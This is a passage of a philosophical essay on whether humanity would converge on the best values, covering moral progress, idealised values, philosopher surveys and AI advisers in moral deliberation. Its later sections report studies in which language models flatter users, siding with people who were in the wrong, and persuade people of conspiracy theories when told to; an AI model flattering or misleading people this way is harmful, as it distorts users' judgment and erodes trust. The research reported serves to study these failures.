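The successful campaigns could also point to visible suffering, which future ones may be unable to do. Abolitionists circulated drawings of slaves packed into ships, and anyone can see that a beaten horse is in pain. A cheerful digital worker would arouse no such sympathy, and a person who never exists cannot be shown to the public. Asking the digital worker whether it had been wronged would not settle the matter if its makers had trained it to give a particular answer. Some people would say that a mind that truly enjoys its work has not been wronged, and they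 may be correct. But society would have to settle that question by argument, with very little help from the pressures that forced earlier generations to pay attention.

### Can a few people persuade the rest?

Moral progress could still continue if a few people cared enough to find the right answers and gradually convinced everyone else. Huemer explains how this might happen, assuming that people have some ability to recognise moral truths, that emotion and culture distort their judgment, and that some people are less biased than others. Because it is hard to think far outside one's own culture, even the best judges usually improve only a little on the views around them. In the seventeenth century, for example, John Locke argued that the state should tolerate other religions, but he excluded atheists. Once his position had become ordinary, later reformers could argue for tolerating atheists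 too.

This process can work even if no one sees the whole truth and almost everyone is heavily biased. Huemer thinks reformers tend to win for two reasons. They reason better than defenders of the status quo, since people who reason badly are less likely to notice society's mistakes. They also tend to have more influence, because the same intelligence and reflectiveness help people become writers, professors and leaders. Such reformers could speak for chickens and future people as well as for themselves, so the process would cover those who can't advocate for themselves.

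But ideas can spread for reasons other than being true. MacAskill warns that false but "memetically powerful" ideas, which are very good at getting people to adopt and repeat them, might become dominant. Educated reformers who met Huemer's two criteria for reliable guides have promoted terrible ideas. In the early twentieth century, eminent scientists and progressive politicians campaigned for eugenics, and about thirty American states passed laws allowing officials to sterilise people they considered unfit.

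Huemer can reply that most countries eventually abandoned these policies, so the errors were temporary. That is fair, but a society can correct its errors only if it stays open to criticism for long enough, and lock-in could end that openness. People must also be able to reach the correct view in small steps. Tolerating atheists is a short step from tolerating other Christians. If the correct view of population size or digital minds is very far from anything people now believe, and the positions in between look no better than the present one, reformers might never reach it.

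The Quakers are the most encouraging example of a moral minority changing the world, but they also show how much such a minority may need. Their community let dissenters keep speaking, they had decades to convince one another, and then, during a political crisis, their message suited people who did not share their convictions. A future minority might have all three advantages, but being right would not guarantee them.

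## Would reflection lead people to the same values?

Many of the pressures behind past moral progress may weaken once human labour loses its value. People could still come to agree through reflection, and they would have far more time and far better help for it. The hope for WAM-convergence therefore depends heavily on what values people who now disagree would hold after a very long period of honest reflection.

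### Reasons to expect agreement

Some moral disagreements come from disagreements about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different effects on society, and better evidence would resolve their disagreement. Other disagreements arise because people contradict principles they already accept. Forethought calls such errors "transparent", because people recognise them once someone points them out. Customs that seem to express foreign values, such as infanticide in very poor societies, may also follow from familiar principles applied in harsher conditions. If most moral disagreement has these causes, it should shrink as people learn more and reason better.

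Nobody has measured how much moral disagreement comes from factual mistakes. Some moral realists explain disagreements away by saying that the people involved share the same underlying values. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* rejects this explanation because it assumes an agreement on values that doesn't exist. Correcting mistakes could even reduce agreement. If one person keeps promises because God commands it and another because it is useful, they might stop agreeing once they learn more about God or about how useful keeping promises is.

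The philosopher Derek Parfit made a more ambitious case in *On What Matters* (2011). He predicted that people who knew all the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences would hold similar beliefs about what matters. He also tried to show that three rival moral theories already support the same principles. On his version of Kant's theory, people should follow the principles that everyone could rationally want everyone to accept. On T. M. Scanlon's theory, they should follow principles that no one could reasonably reject. Rule consequentialists favour the principles whose general acceptance would make things go best.

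Parfit argued that the principles that make things go best are the only ones everyone could rationally choose. If so, nobody could reasonably reject them, and rule consequentialism, Kantian ethics and Scanlon's contractualism all support the same principles. He thought defenders of the three theories had been working toward the same conclusion from different starting points.

Critics can reject the first step, since it seems rational to refuse a principle that makes things go best overall but means losing one's own child. The argument also leaves out egoists and act consequentialists, who judge each act by its own results and have long outnumbered rule consequentialists. A bigger problem for anyone hoping to reach a near-best future this way is that, under Parfit's combined theory, people should follow the principles that make things go best, but the theory doesn't define "best". Two people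 could both accept it and still disagree about whether a galaxy full of bliss is better than one full of art.

Some people expect convergence without relying on moral truth. The "convergent morality thesis" is that a fair share of all possible minds, including ours, would have roughly the same idealised values. Its author puts the chance that this is true at about 75%, which includes the chance that distant minds reach a common aim through an exotic kind of bargaining. The main evidence is the everyday experience that people who reflect often reach conclusions they could have justified to their former selves, and tend to move towards the views of clever people who have thought about a question for longer. If someone had to hand over control of the universe, the author would care more about whether the new owners would work hard to find out what was right than about their current opinions.

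These habits suggest that people share some method for improving their moral views. But most people test the method on others from their own culture, or from cultures that influenced it, and some of the agreement may be conformity. The author concedes that the intuitions are weaker for distant cultures, and weaker for ethics than for mathematics.

### Agreement about means

People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Forethought argues that these things help with almost any aim, so the agreement reveals little about people's aims.

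Hedonists think that pleasure makes a life go well, and preference-satisfaction theorists think that getting what one wants does. Both would cure malaria, although neither values health for its own sake. But if technology let each of them design a mind from scratch, the hedonist might remove everything that interrupts the pleasure, leaving a state of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any wants. The preference theorist might create a mind with many strong wants and a world that satisfies all of them, whether or not this feels especially pleasant. As each design improves by its maker's standard, it may stop improving by the other's, or get worse.

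A more extreme example is a pair of societies, one that ultimately values only paperclips and one that ultimately values only staples. Both would probably forbid theft and reward honest work, because order helps production. A visitor might conclude that they had the same morality. They would disagree only about what the factories should make.

Forethought imagines two people with different ultimate values, each listing improvements in order of priority. Both lists might begin with curing easily treatable diseases and ending extreme poverty, and a great many of the items that follow might also match. Eventually the lists would diverge, and pursuing a near-best future by one person's standard would rule out a near-best future by the other's. The shared items could include nearly everything that anyone now campaigns for and still be a tiny part of achievable value, because the remaining items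 include how to use the galaxies.

This is a strong objection to inferring deep agreement from today's shallow agreement, but it doesn't show that people disagree deeply. People may value some of the goods they agree on, such as friendship and knowledge, for their own sake, though they would still have to agree on how much of one to give up for another.

### How far apart could reflection take people?

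People have done very little moral reflection so far, so it is hard to infer much from how similar their views are now. Forethought compares people to walkers who set out from the same spot. After ten metres they are still close together, whichever directions they took, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart.

How far apart the walkers end up depends on how they walk. If each keeps to a straight line, they are about 16,000 times further apart after a hundred miles than after ten metres. They separate more slowly in the model that Forethought gives in a footnote, which treats reflection as a random walk. Each step goes in a new random direction, as if the next argument were equally likely to push a view any way, so the steps partly cancel each other. Because the directions are independent, the squares of the distances add up, not the distances. After n steps of one metre, a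 walker is typically √n metres from the start, and two walkers are typically √(2n) metres from each other. The gap grows with the square root of time, so 100 times as much reflection puts people 10 times further apart.

Suppose everyone also moves 1% of the way towards a common point before each random step, perhaps because the better arguments tend to favour it. This pull brings two walkers closer by a larger amount the further apart they are, so the gap between them grows only until the pull offsets the random drift.

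| Steps taken | Typical gap with no pull | Typical gap with a 1% pull |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 m | 4.3 m |
| 100 | 14 m | 9 m |
| 10,000 | 141 m | 10 m |

The cases with and without a pull toward the same values are almost indistinguishable after ten steps and completely different after ten thousand. If humanity has taken only its first few steps, the amount of disagreement today is very weak evidence about how much would remain in the end. Optimists and pessimists can therefore agree on everything they observe and still disagree about whether there is a pull.

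Even if reflection pulls people's values toward a common point, the pull might be too weak. A permanent gap of ten metres is too wide if the target is one metre across, and halving the gap takes a pull about four times as strong. Reflection might also pull different people toward different points, or pull most people toward the same mistake. Technology could make the random steps longer, because people who redesign their own minds, or who rely on AI advisers with different training, could change in ways that argument alone would never cause.

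If reflection led people who start with different values to the same ones, the cause would presumably have to be something other than their starting values. Forethought suggests two possibilities. The arguments for the correct moral view might be much stronger than those for any other, or the value of a good experience might be part of the experience itself, so that whoever has it tends to believe it is good.

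Either of these would work on aliens and AI systems as well as on humans, so Forethought doubts the common view that humans would converge with one another but not with other kinds of minds. The convergent morality thesis uses a different argument but also rates this as the least likely possibility. Assuming that human morality has outgrown its evolutionary purpose, it gives a 40% chance that people end up with significantly different values, 45% to convergence that includes some aliens, and 15% to convergence among humans alone.

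### If there is a moral truth

Forethought's main argument against WAM-convergence is that its prospects are poor whether or not moral realism is true, though for different reasons in each case.

If moral realism is true, there is a correct moral view for everyone to converge on. But that view may not resemble what people want, and Forethought expects that most people would find it weird or even alien. The narrowness of the target supports this, since a moral truth that hardly anyone now aims at must differ from what people now care about. Realism therefore makes it more likely that people will share correct moral beliefs, but less likely that they will want to act on them. The strangeness of the correct view could also stop people from believing it.

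Physics offers some reassurance that people can accept strange truths, since physicists accept quantum mechanics, but experiments left them little choice. In ethics the closest thing to an experimental result is an intuition about a case, and philosophers often treat a repugnant conclusion as a reason to reject the theory that implies it. If the moral truth is repugnant to nearly everyone, this method would lead philosophers away from it.

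Many realists would deny that the moral truth could be so foreign. On one common form of realism, moral facts are natural facts about what makes lives go well, and a moral truth unrelated to anyone's concerns would hardly make sense. These realists can accept that some moral truths will surprise people, as the wrongness of slavery surprised many slaveholders, without expecting the truth to be alien. So the realist half of the dilemma shows that convergence isn't guaranteed, but not that it is unlikely.

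### If there is no moral truth

For an anti-realist, "accurate" has to mean accurate by somebody's own standard. The simplest standard is a person's present preferences, but a whole society can't converge on everyone's at once. For example, people want to avoid starvation much more than they want strangers to avoid it, so their preferences favour different people. Idealised values are a more promising standard, because people who disagree now might agree after reflection.

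Forethought argues that people who reflected still wouldn't agree closely enough, because ethics has too many free parameters, meaning questions that neither facts nor logic can settle. Suppose two people both became classical utilitarians and wanted only to maximise the balance of pleasure over pain. They would still have to agree on many such questions, including what pleasure is, which brains or other physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. The candidates include experiences that nobody has had, and some that no human could have without becoming a different person.

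Parfit hoped that people's values would converge, but one of his observations gives a reason to doubt it. He noted that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, listening to music, solving a problem, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy have no distinctive quality in common. If pleasure isn't one thing, hedonists have no single quantity to maximise. They have to decide how much each kind of pleasure counts, and anti-realists think that nothing outside the hedonists themselves makes one decision correct.

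People who aren't utilitarians must also decide whether anything matters besides welfare, how to weigh one good against another, and how quickly additional amounts of the same thing decrease in value. If there were just twenty such questions, and two people had an independent 50% chance of agreeing on each, they would have about a one-in-a-million chance of agreeing on all twenty.

In practice the answers wouldn't be independent, and many disagreements would make little difference to the value of the future. The argument therefore also depends on Forethought's premise that experiences differ greatly in how much value they yield for the same resources, with the vast majority yielding less than half as much as the best. Two hedonists who choose slightly different experiences might then each think the other's future wastes most of its potential value. The premise is speculative because nobody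 has catalogued the experiences it concerns. If it is wrong, rough agreement could be enough to reach one of the best futures.

One could reply that nature has already fixed some of these parameters. All feeling creatures are drawn to some experiences and repelled by others, so even anti-realists might converge on whatever attracts most strongly. Forethought answers that attraction and value can differ, since people often value experiences they aren't drawn to, such as leaving their comfort zone, and some that would be unpleasant in other settings, such as exhausting exercise or sad films. Attraction and value might still coincide after long reflection, but an anti-realist has no particular reason to expect that.

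Some anti-realists may not need convergence. Anyone whose idealised values require only good lives for themselves, their friends and their family, and no atrocities elsewhere, could consider a great many futures near-best. Forethought doubts that its readers have such values.

In reply to Forethought's essay, several commenters said they expected that, after reflection, they would want other people to get what those people want. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith likewise stresses that pluralism, tolerance and helpfulness towards those with different values are part of our own values. If many people cared about this strongly enough, they could all approve of the same future without agreeing about anything else.

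They would have to value a galaxy devoted to someone else's values at least half as much as one devoted to their own. Suppose that the best feasible future by Anna's standards is devoted entirely to her idealised values, and that she values a galaxy devoted to someone else's at a fraction w of one devoted to hers. If other people control nearly everything, the future is about w times as good as the best feasible one by her standards, so it is near-best for her only if w is at least one half. Many people might be that generous towards strangers who want to raise families or compose music, but far fewer would be towards someone who wants a galaxy full of shrines to himself.

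Forethought doubts that the generosity would last. After enough reflection, Anna and her neighbours may be extremely different from the people they are now. If they expect to keep caring about each other's wishes, they may be as mistaken as a six-year-old who is sure that a classmate will be her best friend forever. But concern for others doesn't always depend on similarity, and people already protect animals whose lives are very different from their own. The appeal to generosity is the best answer to the anti-realist half of the dilemma, though it relies on an unusually demanding form of tolerance instead of agreement about what is good.

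### Which idealised self?

The anti-realist half assumes that each person has a single set of idealised values. Carlsmith questions even this in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), which Forethought cites in support of its case.

He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light that bounce between tiny mirrored machines and compute something the present Joe has no concept of. Galaxy Joe warns the present Joe that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculously severe mistake. By assumption, the present Joe would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe. But people also come to agree with those who brainwash them. So he needs some way to tell insight from corruption, and he can't check galaxy Joe's values against an independent moral truth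 if there isn't one.

The same difficulty arises without galactic brains. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or bad logic, but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns this has to decide whether her idealised self would have read it, and her decision determines whether her idealised values are selfish or generous.

Even if the idealised self knew everything, including what the novel says, that wouldn't settle which of two conflicting desires should give way. The order in which someone learns things may also affect the values they end up with. In experiments on professional philosophers, the order in which they judged a set of moral puzzles affected how many went on to endorse the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes harm that someone intends from harm that they merely foresee. This evidence is tentative because the effect didn't appear for every principle.

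Another answer is to let each person reflect in whatever way they now think best. But people are as conflicted about how to reflect as they are about everything else. Under this answer, their present opinions about reflection could not be wrong, even if the method they favoured would lead them into a cult.

Relying on the method that an idealised self would choose is no better, because the reasoning is circular. Someone brainwashed into maximising paperclips would probably be grateful for the brainwashing, since it had taught him to care about paperclips.

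Carlsmith concludes that choosing an idealising procedure is an expression of values. People can consult their hypothetical selves as advisers, but they have to decide which ones to trust and how far. If one person could arrive at several sets of idealised values, there is even less reason to expect two people who start with different values and trust different procedures to arrive at the same set.

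It also makes anti-realist forecasts less definite, because a future may be near-best according to some of a person's idealised selves and poor according to others.

Carlsmith thinks hardly any plausible version of himself would want to spend the world's resources on eating bricks or torturing cats, and that he might reasonably trust many different versions over his present self. But agreement on avoiding terrible futures isn't enough to select one of the best.

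A more modest approach would improve people's situation in small steps, starting with obvious ones such as removing threats and giving them time to think. People would approve each step before it was taken. This is probably good advice, but even small steps involve judgments about what counts as an improvement, and a long series of approved steps can still lead people to very different values.

### What philosophers agree on

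The best evidence about where reflection leads comes from people who study moral questions professionally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*, some theorists give special weight to disagreements among philosophers and professional ethicists, because those groups have thought systematically about moral issues.

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 1,785 philosophers from around the world who publish in English reported which views they accepted or leaned towards. Of the respondents, 62% chose moral realism and 26% anti-realism. They split almost evenly over what makes acts right, with 37% favouring virtue ethics, 32% deontology (on which some duties hold whatever the consequences) and 31% consequentialism. Some chose more than one of these. On what makes a life go well, 53% favoured a list of objective goods, 19% the satisfaction of desires, and 13% hedonism.

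The philosophers also disagreed about questions that could decide the value of a future full of digital minds. When asked what would happen to a person whose brain was replaced by a digital copy, 54% said the person would die and 28% said the person would survive. About 39% thought that some future AI systems would be conscious, and 27% rejected this. Philosophers therefore disagree about whether a civilization that uploaded everyone would be killing its people or giving them new lives.

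Philosophers haven't moved much closer to agreement over time. Among those who took part in both the 2009 and 2020 surveys, support for most positions shifted by less than two percentage points. In ethics, virtue ethics gained about four points and consequentialism lost about four, which isn't obviously a move towards agreement. These are net changes, so they could leave out changes of mind that cancelled out.

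Philosophers agree much more about practical issues than about which moral theory is correct. A 2022 survey covered 364 philosophers, about nine in ten of them ethicists. Of those who took a side, 91% thought that abortion should be legal in the first trimester. Among specialists on punishment, 85% wanted capital punishment to be illegal. In a follow-up with 48 ethicists from randomly chosen American institutions, 98% said that governments are justified in allowing same-sex marriage, and all of them condemned chattel slavery. Both groups were deeply divided over moral theory.

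This agreement between people with rival theories seems to support Parfit's view, but we would also expect it if the theories gave the same verdicts on familiar cases and different ones on unfamiliar cases, as Forethought's argument about means suggests. Politics may also explain some of the agreement, since liberals outnumbered conservatives by about ten to one in these surveys. Only 11% of the conservatives in the larger survey wanted abortion to be legal in the first trimester. They were less predictable on other issues. For example, 62% of them thought it wrong to test cosmetics on animals.

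Philosophers are unsure how much reflection improves moral judgment. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a study of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries. About 88% believed philosophers are better than other people at analysing moral questions, but only about half believed they are also better at reaching the right answer.

Some anti-realists treat this disagreement as evidence that there are no moral truths. Singh replies that the argument undermines itself, because experts also disagree about anti-realism, which would be false by the same reasoning. This reply defends realism, but it doesn't show that people would come to agree, because people can disagree about a question that has a true answer.

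The surveys are still weak evidence about the very long run. Philosophers have decades to think rather than millions of years, and their profession rewards them for defending positions that others reject. Both versions of the random walk would predict roughly this kind of disagreement after only a few steps. But if arguments already pulled strongly towards one moral theory, the people who study them most closely should show some sign of it, and on the foundations of ethics they don't.

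## What would AI advisers add to moral deliberation?

Philosophers still disagree about the foundations of ethics after more than two thousand years of work. In a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) that Forethought quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that the human brain may be unsuited to philosophy. He compares the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can barely do philosophy at all. If he is right, AI systems that reason better than people might settle ethical questions that remain unresolved.

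Besides correcting errors and finding new arguments, advanced AI could make thinking require very few resources. Forethought expects that each person could then run billions of simulations of their own reflection. Each simulation would use a different starting point or method to explore what that person might come to believe over millions of years.

Even flawless reflection might lead people with different values to different conclusions, but AI advice could also fail much earlier. To bring someone to the correct moral view, an AI adviser has to reason well about ethics, and the user has to ask it an open question, meaning one whose answer could overturn the user's present values. The user then has to accept the answer even if it is unwelcome, and the answer has to come before lock-in makes it useless. If each step had an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, all four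 would succeed 41% of the time, or 6% of the time if each chance were 50%.

### Can AI become good at philosophy?

In Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptocurrency and AI safety, worries about whether the wisdom of leading AI systems will inevitably lag behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. Developers improve AI fastest where they have plenty of data and a quick, easy way to score answers. They can score a program by running tests on it, but nobody can score an answer about population ethics that way. Dai adds that people understand much less about why philosophical methods work than about why scientific ones do. He thinks AI could even set philosophy back if it became better at making bad arguments convincing than at finding good ones.

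The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Can AI do philosophy?* that philosophy could advance as fast as AI systems can reason, because it doesn't have to wait for physical experiments as many sciences do. The blogger also gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions.

This reply deals with speed, but Dai worries mainly about checking answers. Experiments slow scientists down, but they also expose mistakes. Mathematicians don't need laboratories either, but a computer can check their proofs line by line. That lets AI make fast progress in mathematics, whereas philosophers have no such way to check their arguments.

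A better argument for optimism is that AI systems might gain philosophical ability along with general intelligence, as humans seem to have done. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing, not for philosophical insight, yet people know things that nobody can verify, such as that stars continue to exist after they recede beyond the observable universe. But as Bentham's Bulldog admits, careful reasoning may only make beliefs more consistent, so an AI system that started from the wrong intuitions could stay wrong.

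In one proposal for training AI in philosophy without known correct answers, human philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, whatever they conclude, and the best systems then grade the next generation. This relies on graders recognising better philosophy than they can produce, as many readers of Parfit can. In a Forethought podcast, Moorhouse is sceptical that repeated self-evaluation would work as well as it needs to. A grader that mistakes eloquence for insight will select an eloquent successor, which may make the same mistake when it grades.

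The researcher Carl Shulman suggests building several superintelligent systems that reason in different ways. Some might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and others to simplicity. People would test them all on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and then ask the most accurate ones about ethics. This should eliminate bad habits of reasoning. But two systems could forecast equally well and have opposite intuitions about whether it is good to create additional happy people, and no forecasting contest would show which was right.

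Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, argues that current language models produce moral judgments but can't reason morally at all, because they don't work out which principles to hold or revise those principles when they conflict. Lu supports this mostly by describing how the models work. They predict the next word, and their developers choose which values to train into them. But Lu defines moral reasoning by what a system can do, not how it does it, so only tests of whether models can derive and revise principles could settle the question.

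### Helping people agree

Most experiments on AI and moral or political discussion have tested something more modest than finding the truth. The best known are in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), who built a system called the Habermas Machine and tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

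Each member of a small group, usually five people, wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system then held a simulated election and showed the group the winners. Members criticised the statement they liked best, and the system revised it.

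In 75 groups, participants compared the machine's statement with one by a human mediator, an ordinary participant who could earn a bonus for writing the more popular statement. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Their opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues scored each group by the difference between the percentages on the two sides, so a group that split four to one scored 60 and a group that split three to two scored 20. The average score rose by about eight points, as if one person in every five groups had switched to the majority side. The average didn't change among 372 other people who only read and rated one another's opinions.

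The team also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. Separate groups often moved in the same direction. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and the share who wanted easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%, while opinion on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no sign that a slant in the machine's statements caused these shifts. We would expect this pattern if good arguments pull people towards the same values, but we would also expect it from people who share a country and its political culture.

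These experiments measured agreement, not accuracy. The Habermas Machine can't check facts, and the assembly left out the expert testimony that such events usually include. According to a later paper on the system, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed. A machine that predicts endorsement could presumably also have helped eighteenth-century slaveholders agree on views that were morally wrong.

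Critics also question whether agreement is the right aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should be steered towards consensus. It also stresses that participants must be able to trace and contest how a system represents what they said. Tessler and colleagues answer that a group statement can describe a lasting disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair.

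Li, Qian and colleagues (*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, 2026) used AI to question people rather than to draft statements for them. They assigned 1,173 Americans to 391 groups of three to discuss facial recognition, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or funding for public broadcasting. Before the discussion, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, or watched an unrelated video.

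The groups that had talked to the chatbot then had better discussions, with fuller justifications and more effort to find agreement. About 62% of them scored above the median group that had watched the video. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start. Writing alone didn't improve the discussions, and it left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did.

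The same language model questioned the participants and did the scoring, so it may have favoured people who had picked up its way of talking. Li and colleagues checked its scores against those of another model and of human raters, which reduces this worry. They measured the quality of discussion, and a group can argue respectfully, with good justifications, and still reach the wrong conclusion. With the chatbot, participants changed their minds more before the discussion and less during it, so the total shift was about the same in all three conditions.

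### Persuasion and truth

Testing whether AI favours the truth requires questions with known answers. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used conspiracy theories. An automated fact-check rated about 91% of them false. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI system that argued either for or against it.

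When OpenAI's GPT-4o argued against the theory, belief in it fell by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale. When it argued for the theory, belief rose by 11.9 points. The difference between the two effects was too small to distinguish from chance. In an experiment with a version of GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards, participants rated the misleading AI about as unbiased as the honest one, and its arguments as stronger. So people can't tell good advice from bad by whether they feel they've learned something.

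The truth did have some advantages. In the same experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. When the researchers admitted the deception and had an AI system rebut the false claims, belief fell below its starting level. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its ability to mislead people by roughly two-thirds and left its ability to correct them about the same. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

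Developers can therefore give truth an advantage, at least on factual questions. Even then, the model raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points, although only about 6% of the claims it made for them were clearly false. A careful selection of true statements can mislead. The safeguard would be weaker on moral questions, because "use only accurate arguments" has a clear meaning only where someone can check accuracy. An adviser could describe the population of a future civilization without factual error and still argue badly about whether that civilization was worth creating.

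### Flattery and shared errors

Commercial AI systems might also give bad moral advice because users like hearing that they are right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested eleven models from American, European and Chinese developers. The models endorsed what users had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were, but the models took their side 51% of the time on average.

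The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with either a flattering or a more critical model. Those who talked to the flattering one became about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Across the experiments, people also trusted the flattering replies more and were more inclined to use the model again, so a company that competes for users has a reason to keep the flattery. The models in the study, such as GPT-4o, are old by now, and developers can train later ones to flatter less, but competition for users still gives them a reason not to.

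Cheng and colleagues measured influence in their experiments and used a crowd's verdict to decide which answers were wrong. That standard is reasonable for judging whether someone should have made a friend wait out of spite, but it would be a poor one for judging moral reformers, since a crowd in 1700 would have ruled against nearly every critic of slavery.

The flattery also weakens a popular test for moral truth. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking many different AI systems and trusting them where they agree. Suppose eleven advisers each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question on which the user has no opinion. If they reason independently and all give the same answer, the odds that it is correct are about 86 to 1. If they all share the same sources of error, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one adviser's answer, and the odds are only 3 to 2.

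Real models are somewhere in between. Different companies train them on much of the same human writing and adjust them to please similar users. Models from many companies tend to flatter users, for example, for a reason unrelated to truth. If such models agreed that a future was good, they might only be repeating what most of their training data assumed. Agreement would be much better evidence if it came from systems with very different training and methods of reasoning, as in Shulman's proposal.

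### Which questions people ask

Even a perfectly honest AI adviser's contribution to moral deliberation depends on what its user wants to know. Forethought compares AI advisers to those politicians choose, who broadly share the politician's outlook and advise on how to carry it out, not on whether it is mistaken. Someone might similarly let an AI system reflect on ethics only within limits that stop it from questioning their religion, their environmentalism, or their belief that only biological humans matter.

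Such an adviser could do harm by doing its job well. It would remove contradictions from the user's view, find facts that support it, and prepare answers to every objection, so the original premise would stay the same and become much harder to challenge. A user who assumed that digital minds don't matter might receive an excellent plan for using billions of them as labour. All advisers must share some premises with their users, who would otherwise have no reason to trust them, but the danger comes from premises that the user treats as beyond question.

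AI could deepen disagreements between rival groups if each used different AI advisers. One reader of Forethought's newsletter predicted that different AI systems would give different advice and strengthen the factions that used them, and that the systems would eventually need their own United Nations. Forethought's writers replied that they don't expect AI advice to bring everyone to the same moral view either.

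False ideas could also win out because they spread faster. If a true idea and a false one start with equally many believers, and the true idea's following grows by 50% a year while the false idea's doubles, the false idea will have about 18 times as many believers after ten years. Forethought describes an extreme case in which most people who consider an idea adopt it, and holding it then makes them less likely to reconsider. A society might never abandon such a belief, even if everyone had entered the discussion in good faith.

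AI advisers could make this more likely by finding the most appealing version of an idea for each listener, or less likely by pointing out its flaws early. The evidence from Costello and colleagues is mixed. Participants said they had heard more new information from the AI that promoted conspiracy theories, and people like to repeat surprising news. But those conversations had little effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote, while conversations that debunked a theory had a large positive effect.

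### Unwelcome answers and limited time

People who ask an AI adviser an open question might not accept a correct answer if it is very strange. Forethought suspects that most people today would dismiss the exercise as senseless, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or find their more reflective selves alien. The adviser could explain its reasoning, but an argument that would convince people after a million years of thought might not convince them in an afternoon. Forethought compares this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

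The user could defer to the adviser without understanding the argument. That would be wise if the adviser were reliable, but Costello and colleagues' participants were poor at distinguishing reliable advisers from merely persuasive ones, and deferring to a merely persuasive one would be disastrous. A cautious user therefore has good reason to reject some correct answers.

Developers face the same problem on a larger scale. Forethought has raised the possibility that people will select against AI systems whose moral conclusions seem weird, and so lock in something mediocre. This would screen out many real errors, since most bizarre moral conclusions are probably wrong. But if the correct view is bizarre by present standards, it would be screened out too, and users would never learn that an adviser had reached it.

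Moral advice also has to arrive before people make the decisions it bears on. Fast AI reasoning helps, but Dai worries partly about the order in which AI gains abilities. If AI transforms technology and military power before it becomes good at philosophy, people may have to make permanent decisions, such as who controls other star systems, with AI advisers that are brilliant at engineering but mediocre at ethics.

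Human attention is a further limit. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that however quickly an AI mediator works, participants still have to read, write and keep returning to the discussion. It explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would save time, but over a long reflection each representative would have to predict how its user would respond to arguments the user had never heard, and the user would struggle to notice a wrong prediction. If people insisted on following every step, the process would move only as fast as they could read, and someone less patient might make the permanent decisions first.

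## Would people act on what they learned was best?

Even if AI advisers convinced everyone of the correct moral view, people might not act on it. That depends partly on how moral beliefs connect to motives, which philosophers disagree about.

### Beliefs and motives

According to the version of internalism that Bromwich (2013) discusses, anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something will necessarily be motivated to do it. Externalists disagree. They think someone could sincerely believe that stealing is wrong and be no less inclined to steal.

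Externalists often appeal to the "amoralist". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes this figure as an apparently rational, strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgments but is indifferent to them. Externalists also point to psychopaths and people with depression. Internalists reply that someone completely unmoved by morality uses moral words without holding moral beliefs. *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?* describes this as the standard exchange between the two sides.

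Forethought argues that people might fail to act well whether internalism or externalism is true, so a forecast doesn't require settling the dispute. If internalism is true, acquiring a moral belief may push people to act against their own interests, so they might prefer not to find out what is right. This may be why people dislike lectures about how much they should give to charity. An AI adviser makes such lectures easy to avoid, because users can simply not ask. If externalism is true, people might learn what is right and still not do it, just as many people already believe they should give more to charity but don't.

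Even if internalism is true and moral beliefs always motivate people to some degree, other motives can outweigh that motivation. Someone who becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong may want a burger slightly less and still eat it.

People may also refuse to follow a view they expect to hold later. In Forethought's example, someone is buying a birthday present for their partner. They strongly suspect that after countless years of reflection they would sincerely want to spend the money differently, because they could no longer justify putting their partner's interests above anyone else's. Few people would follow that later view when choosing the present.

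Forethought notes that if a strong form of moral realism is true, reflection might itself make people want to do good, even if they didn't before. If so, the people who have reflected most might already show some sign of this desire.

### Do ethicists behave better?

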